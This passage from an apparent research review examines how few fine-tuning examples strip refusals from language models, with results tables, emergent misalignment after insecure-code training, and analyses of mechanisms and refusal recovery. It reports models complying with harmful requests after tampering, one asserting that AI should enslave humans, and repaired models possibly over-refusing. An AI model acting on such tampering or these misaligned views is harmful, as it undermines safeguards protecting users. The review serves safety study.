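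Newer models have not needed more examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, which is mainly about restoring refusals afterwards, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 100 harmful examples and tested them on the same 330 requests as Qi and colleagues. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 95.5% in Llama 3 8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% in Mistral 7B and from 12.1% to 98.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, it rose from 0% to 96.4%. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a single prompt was enough to undo safety training. According to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*, this worked in fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

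| Harmful examples | Model | Rate before | Rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| 10 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| about 30 | GPT-4 | 6.8% | close to 100% | Zhan and colleagues |
| 50 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 87.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| 50 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 80.3% | Qi and colleagues |
| 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 91.8% | Qi and colleagues |
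| 100 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 80.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| 100 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 100 | Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 100 | Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 100 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 100 | GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 340 | GPT-4 | 6.8% | 94.9% | Zhan and colleagues |
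| 500 | Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 98.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 500 | Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 99.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 500 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 99.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1,000 | Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 99.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1,000 | Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 100.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1,000 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 100.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

### The curve flattens early

Going from 100 to 1,000 examples made very little difference. Out of 330 requests, Llama 3 answered 13 more, Mistral 5 more and Qwen 4 more. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already leveled off at ten examples, since its three rates differ by only a few requests, up or down. Only Llama-2 answered clearly more requests as the number of examples grew, from 165 after ten examples to 265 after fifty.

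The smallest sufficient dataset depends on the threshold $\phi$. If $\phi$ is 0.8, ten examples are enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fifty for Llama-2. But with 100 examples Llama-2 answered 264 requests, which is exactly 80% and so doesn't exceed the threshold. Under a strict threshold, fifty examples overturned its refusals and 100 did not, though the results differ by only one request, far less than the variation between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured. If $\phi$ is 0.5, Llama-2 with ten examples also falls one request short.

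The two results for Llama-2 with 100 examples, 80.0% and 95.2%, come from the same model and test requests. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that labels each answer harmful or harmless, while Qi and colleagues used a strict five-point rule. The training data and training runs also differed.

The minimum number of examples is probably lower than these counts. None of the three 2023 teams optimized individual examples for their effect on the model, and they mostly tried round numbers of examples. Four examples, or even two, might have been enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the smallest dataset in that experiment had ten.

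### When the teacher means no harm

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three open models on datasets for ordinary tasks, namely solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), turning questions into database queries (SQL Create) and summarizing conversations (SAMSum). None of these datasets was designed to affect refusals, but the harmful compliance rate rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

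| Training data | Examples in the full dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 7,470 | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Conversation summaries | 16,000 | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| Database queries | over 70,000 | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Harmful examples | 100 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The paper gives the sizes of the full datasets but not how much of each the researchers used. If they used all of the mathematics data, they trained on 75 times as many mathematics examples as harmful ones. The mathematics data raised Llama's rate by 6 points, and the harmful data raised it by 94. With $\phi$ at 0.5, no ordinary dataset overturned the refusals of any of the three models, but 100 harmful examples overturned them in all three.

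The number of examples explains little of the difference in damage between the ordinary datasets. Training on summaries did more damage than training on database queries in every model, although the full query dataset is more than four times as large. For Qwen, the mathematics data added 8 harmful answers out of 330, which could easily be noise.

Qi and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they trained the same two models on harmful and ordinary data and scored the answers the same way. Training on the 14,624 ordinary examples in Dolly raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama-2. (The starting rates differ slightly from those in the harmful experiment because the system prompts differed.) In both models, ten harmful examples raised the rate by more than four times as much as Dolly did.

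Training on ordinary data also weakens safety in newer and larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on Dolly substantially raised harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their harmfulness scores after training averaged 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are average scores per answer, so they are not directly comparable to compliance rates.

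Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals more on some topics than others, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the most affected. They suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less well. A model that answers a harmful request doesn't always give a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. Llama answered more requests than before, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

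Experiments have had different results on whether further passes over ordinary data make a model more harmful. Qi and colleagues found that harmfulness fell slightly between one and five passes over Alpaca. They think overfitting made the model worse at giving harmful answers too. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness stayed level or kept rising.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed 100 harmful examples into each of the three ordinary datasets. Llama's rate rose to between 93.6% and 99.1%, about the same as with the harmful examples alone. If they used the whole query dataset, harmful examples made up only 0.14% of the mix. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of harmful examples matters much more than their share, at least when the rest of the data doesn't counteract compliance.

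### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In the experiments described so far, the training data either showed compliance with harmful requests or was unrelated to it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans.

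The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training and never before it. GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after training.

The broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code is a separate change from the loss of refusals. Models trained on the insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment. A single measure of safety would therefore miss one of the two changes, and the 6,000 insecure-code examples aren't comparable to the counts for refusals.

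Two control experiments show that the number of examples alone doesn't produce the effect. Training on 6,000 pieces of secure code did not cause similar misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters. In teaching theory, a learner who sees insecure code that a user asked for can keep the hypothesis that the assistant is helpful. That hypothesis is much harder to reconcile with insecure code given to an unsuspecting user.

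### How much narrow data it takes

Most studies of emergent misalignment use several thousand examples. Betley and colleagues also found the effect with 14,927 number sequences, most strongly when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses 4,100 examples per dataset and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of open models, includes only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to be due to too little data. The researchers chose these sizes in advance, so although the results show that a few thousand examples can be enough, fewer might also work.

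The composition of the data matters more here than it does for refusals. When insecure code was mixed with benign examples, at least 75% of the dataset had to be insecure code for the effect to appear, according to follow-up work that Betley and colleagues summarize. That would be 4,500 examples in a dataset of 6,000. But 100 harmful examples removed refusals even when ordinary data greatly outnumbered them. A likely reason is that good answers are evidence that the assistant doesn't mean harm, whereas a solved mathematics problem is no evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

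A dose-response curve exists for the amount of training, but not for the number of distinct examples. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during fine-tuning and found that models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 update steps. The probability of misaligned choices then kept rising during the first pass over the data and leveled off on further passes, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

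*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Yuchen Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment with the training loss on the narrow task. Misalignment mostly rose as the loss fell. The researchers tried different training schedules to find a model that had learned the task equally well but was better aligned, and found no strong case. If this holds generally, the number of examples matters mainly because it affects how well the model learns the task.

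Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is a reliable way to prevent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while preserving over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues also saw the task skill emerge first, but it kept improving as misalignment grew, so they doubt that early stopping is a simple remedy. The two findings are compatible if a model can learn most but not all of the task before misalignment begins.

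### Replications and doubts

Other groups have found emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, legal, financial and security advice, with rates of up to 40%. It also occurs in models that never had safety training. A base version of Qwen gave misaligned answers at a high rate after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code, so the effect can't come only from flaws in how developers train their assistants.

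Larger models are generally more susceptible. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5, compared with 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. Refusals follow a different pattern, since GPT-3.5 Turbo lost them after ten examples. This may be because inferring a hidden intent from flawed code takes more ability than copying an openly compliant answer.

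But the effect is less dependable than the loss of refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Other researchers have reported it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so the result must depend heavily on the dataset and on how much misalignment a study requires to count the effect as present.

In *Position* (2026), training on two datasets of harmless but unusual preferences produced misaligned answers at rates of 5.88% and 4.52%. An earlier study reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Rates this low don't show that a model learned anything from malicious content. The rates of 20% and 50% in OpenAI's larger models are harder to dismiss, especially since the secure-code control showed no similar effect.

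In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers induced misalignment with narrow data, and at first a small number of good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. But the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A very small count may therefore measure how quickly a model picks up a surface feature such as length. This could also affect experiments on refusals, because a compliant answer is usually much longer than a refusal.

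### Failures to overturn a behavior

Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 complied with 94.9% of requests in the main test. This probably overstates how far the change extended, because the test requests came from the same sources as the training data. When given another 16 requests that were more complex and potentially more dangerous, the model answered 10 and refused 6, though it answered those 6 as well after further prompting.

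A model can also resist harmful training because its developer prepared it for an attack. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), researchers kept training defended models on harmful data and measured their harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the open model Zephyr with a defense called VAA never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate they used. However, it was much less capable than ordinary Zephyr, with a capability score of 0.425 before the attack compared with 0.664.

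With the same defense, Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 during the attack and then fell back to 0.241, so measuring only at the end would have missed the peak. Its capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255 during the run. Training had made the model more harmful but much less useful to an attacker, so the attack would not count as a success under a definition that requires the model to keep its abilities.

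### Which models and behaviors are missing

The table of harmful examples covers only a few model families. Its open models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its closed models all come from OpenAI. There is some evidence for larger open models. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which Mixtral and versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters refused only about 1% of unsafe instructions after harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also trained 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, but to study how quickly they could restore safety.

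The newest model in the table dates from April 2025. Unlike many newer models, the table's models do not write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Such reasoning could make refusals harder or easier to remove. Closed models can appear only if their vendors sell fine-tuning, and their results reflect the vendors' checks as well as the models. After Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about their results, the company began filtering some harmful training prompts, but the researchers' dataset still got through.

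The tests mostly consist of single written requests in English. They don't show how many examples it would take to make a model carry out a harmful task with software tools, or to remove a safety behavior other than refusal. Failed attempts are probably underrepresented, since a team that trains a model on ten examples and sees no change has less reason to publish than a team whose model stops refusing.

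## Why a few examples are enough in language models

A model that loses most of its refusals after ten examples resembles the learner that ranks "refuse all" first and "comply with all" second. Researchers have offered several explanations for why language models behave this way. More than one may be right, but they differ on whether refusals should be as easy to restore as to remove, and recovery experiments provide evidence on this question.

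### Both behaviors are already in the model

The simplest explanation is that safety training leaves the model's tendency to answer harmful requests in place and adds a small change that makes it refuse them instead. Training on a harmful example then pushes the model toward one of two behaviors it already has, without teaching it anything new about crime.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examined how safety training changes a model, using small models trained on artificial data and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Safety training encouraged the models to represent safe and unsafe instructions as separate clusters. According to the summary of this study in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), safety training adjusts the weights only minimally, in a way that pushes unsafe inputs into the weights' null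 space, the set of inputs that a weight matrix turns into zero.

If safety training moved the model's weights only a short distance, compliant weights are still nearby. This suggests that a few examples could be enough to overturn the safety behavior, because the anchored bound grows with the distance to the nearest compliant weights. But a small change in the weights doesn't show that the old behavior survived safety training.

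Examining a damaged model's internal states gives more direct evidence. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions. The resulting model answered 59.6% of harmful requests. They examined it with a logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. So the model still computed a refusal, but that signal no longer determined its answer.

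The behavior that competes with refusal may not predate safety training. The base version of Olmo 3 that Latif and colleagues tested helped with only 39% of harmful requests, whereas fine-tuned models in other experiments answered more than 95%. The tests and models differ, but a simple return to pretrained behavior would be unlikely to produce such high rates. Compliance more likely comes from training to follow instructions, which happens alongside safety training and uses far more data. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a recipe in which about one in 190 supervised examples is a safety example. Training on a harmful example may just extend the model's helpfulness to the few requests that safety training had excluded.

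### A small number of directions

Refusals might depend on only a few directions in the weights, like the policy in the diamond game. Zhang and colleagues looked for such directions in the gradient of a single refusal example. For each weight matrix, they split the gradient $G$ into simple patterns by singular value decomposition:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{share of the first } k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

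Each pattern $u_i v_i^\top$ is one direction of change, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The matrices have thousands of singular values, but the largest few accounted for most of the gradient:

| Directions kept | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

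Different refusals also pushed the weights in similar directions. The overlap between the gradient of one general refusal and the average gradient over a set of 256 was between 0.75 and 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers moved the weights of damaged models along only the strongest directions, about 20 directions were enough to restore refusals to their earlier level. However, an appendix gives 50 as the number needed for a near-complete match.

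The table is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear layer, the gradient from one token position is a single pattern $u v^\top$, so a text of 30 tokens can produce at most 30 patterns, whatever its subject. A sentence from a recipe would also give a concentrated gradient. The overlap scores are similarly weak evidence because two subspaces can overlap by chance, and larger ones overlap more. Zhang and colleagues give no chance level for comparison. The repair along 20 to 50 directions is stronger evidence.

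Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether these directions are specific to safety. They subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their safety-trained versions and ranked the directions in each difference by strength. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top-ranked directions. Directions specific to safety should matter for harmful training but not for mathematics.

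In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of the directions accounted for 46% of the rise in harmfulness and 43% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 20% and 21% for a random quarter. The researchers conclude that these are simply directions in which any training has a large effect. When they removed the top directions from an update that mixed mathematics with harmful examples, both mathematical skill and harmfulness fell. The updates from harmful training also overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from safety training.

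The match is looser in Llama 2 7B. The top quarter of directions accounted for 36% of the rise in harmfulness and a random quarter for 10%, while the figures for mathematics were 40% and 30%. The directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics in that model. But the top 1%, about 40 directions per matrix, accounted for only 4% of the rise in harmfulness, so harmful training doesn't simply reverse safety training along its few strongest directions.

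These results are stronger evidence against a separate safety module than against the idea that refusals depend on a small number of directions. A few examples can still be enough to overturn refusals even if other skills use the same directions. This sharing would explain why training on ordinary data, such as mathematics, weakens refusals, since it has to change the same weights.

### The first words of a response

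A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Safety training could make a model refuse by changing only the first few tokens of its response. Nearly any continuation of "I'm sorry" is a refusal, and after a helpful opening the model continues as it would for any other request. Fine-tuning would then only have to change the opening to overturn the behavior. A handful of examples could be enough, since the same few openings suit thousands of requests.

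According to Ponkshe and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment training influences only the first few output tokens, and that training that reaches deeper makes models more robust. The paper also introduced a fine-tuning method that keeps the first output tokens from changing much. When Zhang and colleagues used this method to train Llama 2 7B on database queries, the harmful compliance rate rose from 0% to 3.3%, compared with 15.4% after standard fine-tuning. Most of the damage from standard fine-tuning therefore apparently came from changes to the first tokens.

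In another test of the idea, Guo and colleagues made damaged models begin every answer with a refusal phrase, without further training. If safety depended entirely on the first words, this should have restored it. The harmful compliance rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for a version trained on 256 safety examples, so the first words can't be the whole explanation.

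This account is also limited to refusals. It does not explain why a model that has become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code gives bad answers to harmless questions, since the original model did not refuse those questions.

### Why harmless data might bend towards harm

If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, a random update would almost entirely miss them, so it is puzzling that training on ordinary data does any damage. With $d$ such directions in a model with $n$ weights, the expected share of the update's squared length that falls along them is $d/n$. For 1,000 directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million.

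Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training starts out missing the sensitive directions and then curves into them. They measure damage as the drop $\Delta u$ in the average log-probability of the desired safe responses. If the safety-trained weights $\theta_0$ are the best possible for those responses, a small change $\Delta\theta$ costs approximately

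$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ records how strongly the response probabilities react to movement in each direction. Let $P$ keep only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions, and let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_0$. The theory has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the curvature in $F$ lies in $d$ directions, and in each of these it is at least $\lambda$.
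- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in those directions, so $\lVert Pg \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so $\lVert F^{1/2} P\, (\nabla g)\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$.

Here $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. To see what follows, treat training as continuous movement with velocity $-g$. The velocity changes as the weights move, and its rate of change at the start is $(\nabla g)\,g$. After time $t$ the weights have moved by

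$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The formula resembles the one for a thrown ball, with a term for initial speed and a term for acceleration. In the sensitive directions the speed term almost vanishes, and the acceleration term leaves a drift of at least $\gamma t^2/2$, weighted by $F^{1/2}$. Putting this drift into the quadratic formula for damage gives

$$\Delta u \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

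Training for twice as long multiplies the drift by 4 and the damage by 16. The damage is negligible at first and then grows quickly, which could look like a sudden failure.

The gradient from harmful examples points into the sensitive directions from the start, even without this mechanism, so drift grows in proportion to $t$ and damage in proportion to $t^2$. Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case and concentrate on the other one, where damage grows in proportion to $t^4$. Early in training $t^2$ is much larger than $t^4$, so the theory might explain accidental damage from ordinary data, but it doesn't explain why ten harmful examples are enough.

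### What the fourth-power result depends on

The derivation assumes gradient descent with very small steps, a smooth loss, and a model that starts at the optimum for safety. An appendix relaxes the last assumption to a local quadratic lower bound on the damage. Training must also run long enough for the acceleration term to exceed any small drift from the initial gradient, but not so long that the expansion fails.

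The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for damage has an error of order $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3$. The weights move a distance proportional to $t$, so the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. The proof includes this error term, so its conclusion that the damage is at least of order $t^4$ needs a further assumption.

An original example with two weights, $s$ and $r$, shows what can go wrong. Let the damage be $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - c\,r^2)^2$. At the starting point $(0,0)$, only $s$ is a sensitive direction. Suppose fine-tuning pushes $r$ at speed 1 and accelerates $s$ at rate $\gamma$, so that $r = t$ and $s = \gamma t^2/2$. All three conditions hold, and the damage is

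$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - c\right)^2 t^4.$$

If $c = \gamma/2$, there is no damage, because the valley of safe weights bends with the path. The paper's appendix on changing geometry excludes such cases by requiring the coupling to outweigh the rotation of the sensitive directions, but the main statement of the result omits this requirement.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues found that $F$ is concentrated in few directions in the models they examined. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, a larger overlap mostly went with more harmful answers, except on one dataset. With LoRA, the relation was unclear. They did not measure the coupling $\gamma$, which they say would take too much computation, or check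 whether damage grows with $t^4$. The overlap also can't show whether the path curved into the sensitive directions, because it would be large even if the path had pointed that way from the beginning.

### Collapse without conflicting examples

Another explanation for accidental damage is that an ordinary dataset may contain a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety, and that these do most of the harm. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset that conflicted least with safety, according to two measures from earlier work. Before this fine-tuning, the three versions had answered between 0% and 6.2% of harmful requests.

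| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first measure | Least conflict, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Plus 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Plus 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflicting examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but models still answered more than half of the harmful requests in all six. Conflicting examples make the loss of safety behavior worse, but it can happen without them.

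These rates are far higher than those other researchers measured after training on thousands of ordinary examples. The training method explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues trained all of the weights, and when they used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples instead, the standard Llama model answered only 2.4% of harmful requests. Full training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues would allow for tampering to count as successful. Qwen 2.5 7B lost much of its safety behavior with less general damage. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

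The paper traces the collapse to the last layers. For safety prompts, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix in one part of the final layer rose to 11.2 times its earlier value, but for a science quiz it rose to 1.2 times. The researchers also used activation patching to copy internal states from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing.

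That last figure is weak evidence of where the damage is. Only the conversion into token scores comes after the final layer, so copying that layer's output would restore the preference wherever the damage was. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying their states restored less of the preference, which means the later layers of the damaged model were undoing part of the repair.

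Some of the rise in the Fisher measurements may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the gradient of a refusal's log-probability. This gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain to refuse and grows when refusal becomes unlikely. The same effect may explain an apparent conflict between two papers. Springer and colleagues theorize that safety lies in sharply curved directions, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training made most layers about a hundred times flatter on this measure. In both papers, the curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

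### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to the distribution that supplied the most training data, a tendency they call elasticity. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so on this view further training of almost any kind should pull a model back towards its pretrained behavior.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Because the model has limited capacity, fitting one dataset better means fitting another worse. Let $D_1$ be a large dataset such as the pretraining text, $D_2$ a small one such as the safety data, and $D_3$ a still smaller addition. As $D_3$ grows, the fit to $D_2$ worsens faster than the fit to $D_1$ by a factor of the order of

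$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches further.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, as in data poisoning. Fine-tuning leaves out both $D_1$ and $D_2$, so neither can influence the weight updates, and the theorem is at best an analogy for what happens to a chat model. It also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

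They support the idea with two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved three checkpoints while training a base model and collected responses from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions use different texts, so the loss might be lower only because a less trained checkpoint's responses are easier to predict.

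In the other experiment, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results suggest that more safety training of the same kind doesn't make refusals harder to remove, but they don't show that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior.

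Ponkshe and colleagues scored the same models before safety training, after it, and after harmful fine-tuning, which allows a rough check. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 7B went from 4.27 as a base model to 1.74 after safety training, then back up to 3.41 after 4,000 harmful examples. In four of the five models, harmful fine-tuning moved the score part of the way back to the base model's. Qwen 2.5 7B went past its base score of 1.90, to 2.12. A pull towards pretraining can't take a model past its pretrained behavior, so at least in that case the harmful examples must have set the direction of the change.

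### Recovery as a test

If elasticity makes refusals easy to remove, it should also make them hard to restore. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took models they had trained on 100 harmful examples and trained them again on one harmful request paired with a refusal.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
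| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 was trained on ten safety examples because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer. Ten examples also cut its rate of harmful responses from 12.4% to 0.0% after ordinary training on database queries. Safety recovered about as completely after training on 1,000 harmful examples as after training on 100. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over a single safety example.

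An algorithm had picked the single repair example from 256 candidates, whereas nobody had optimized the 100 harmful ones, so the comparison doesn't show that repair needs only a hundredth as many examples as damage. The choice of example mattered. In Llama 2, training on a refusal of a very general request cut the harmful compliance rate from 95.2% to at most 0.3%, while training on a refusal about malware cut it to 16.4%.

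Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern after accidental damage. Ten safety examples reduced the rate to 0% in models that had trained on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 examples did the same in models that had trained on 5,000.

If both behaviors remain in the model, an example only has to switch between them, so one would expect a few examples to be enough to recover refusal. Such quick recovery also fits the idea that refusals depend on a few directions, along which the weights can move either way, and the idea that the opening words of a response decide the rest. In none of these three explanations is compliance a more natural state than refusal. The theory of Springer and colleagues explains little about recovery, because a refusal example acts on the sensitive directions immediately, and curvature plays no part in that simple case.

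Elasticity fits the experiment worst, because it predicts that a model that complies with nearly every request should be close to its pretrained behavior and hard to align again. One could reply that the harmful dataset is even smaller than the original safety data, so its influence should disappear first. But then the theory would be compatible with both easy and difficult recovery, and the experiment couldn't support it.

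Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of recovery with a theorem of their own. Suppose that the curvature of the loss has an effective rank of at most $r$ and a largest value of at most $\ell$, and that the squared gradient is always at least $2\mu$ times the remaining loss. Gradient descent then reduces the remaining loss to $\epsilon$ in a number of steps of order

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log \frac{\text{initial excess loss}}{\epsilon},$$

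which doesn't depend on the number of weights. This explains why a large model can learn the refusal as quickly as a small one. It doesn't explain why learning one refusal makes the model refuse 330 other requests, because the theorem concerns only the loss on the training example.

The anchored learner from earlier suggests why extra harmful training needn't make recovery harder. With $\lambda = 1$, three compliant examples moved the component of the weights along $\theta_0$ from 5 to −0.5, where the loss is zero, so further copies would change nothing. With −0.5 as the new anchor, a single refusal example of the same length raises the component to 0.5, and the learner refuses again. Repair takes fewer examples than the damage did because safety training had moved the weights far past the boundary, while harmful training stopped just beyond it.

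In this illustration, the repaired learner also ends up close to the boundary, so it should be easier to overturn a second time. A second round of harmful training would help show whether the repair restored the safety behavior or only added superficial refusals, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

### Whether repaired models refuse too much

A model that refused every request would have a harmful compliance rate of zero. The repaired models kept their skills, so they aren't refusing everything. After recovery from ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 scored 84.9% on school mathematics, the same as before recovery, and the other models lost at most a few tenths of a point on their tasks.

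After being repaired with a single example, the models refused more harmful requests than they had before any fine-tuning. Mistral answered about 54 of the 330 requests, down from 78 originally. Llama 3 and Qwen also answered fewer than they had originally. Some of this extra caution could extend to harmless requests.

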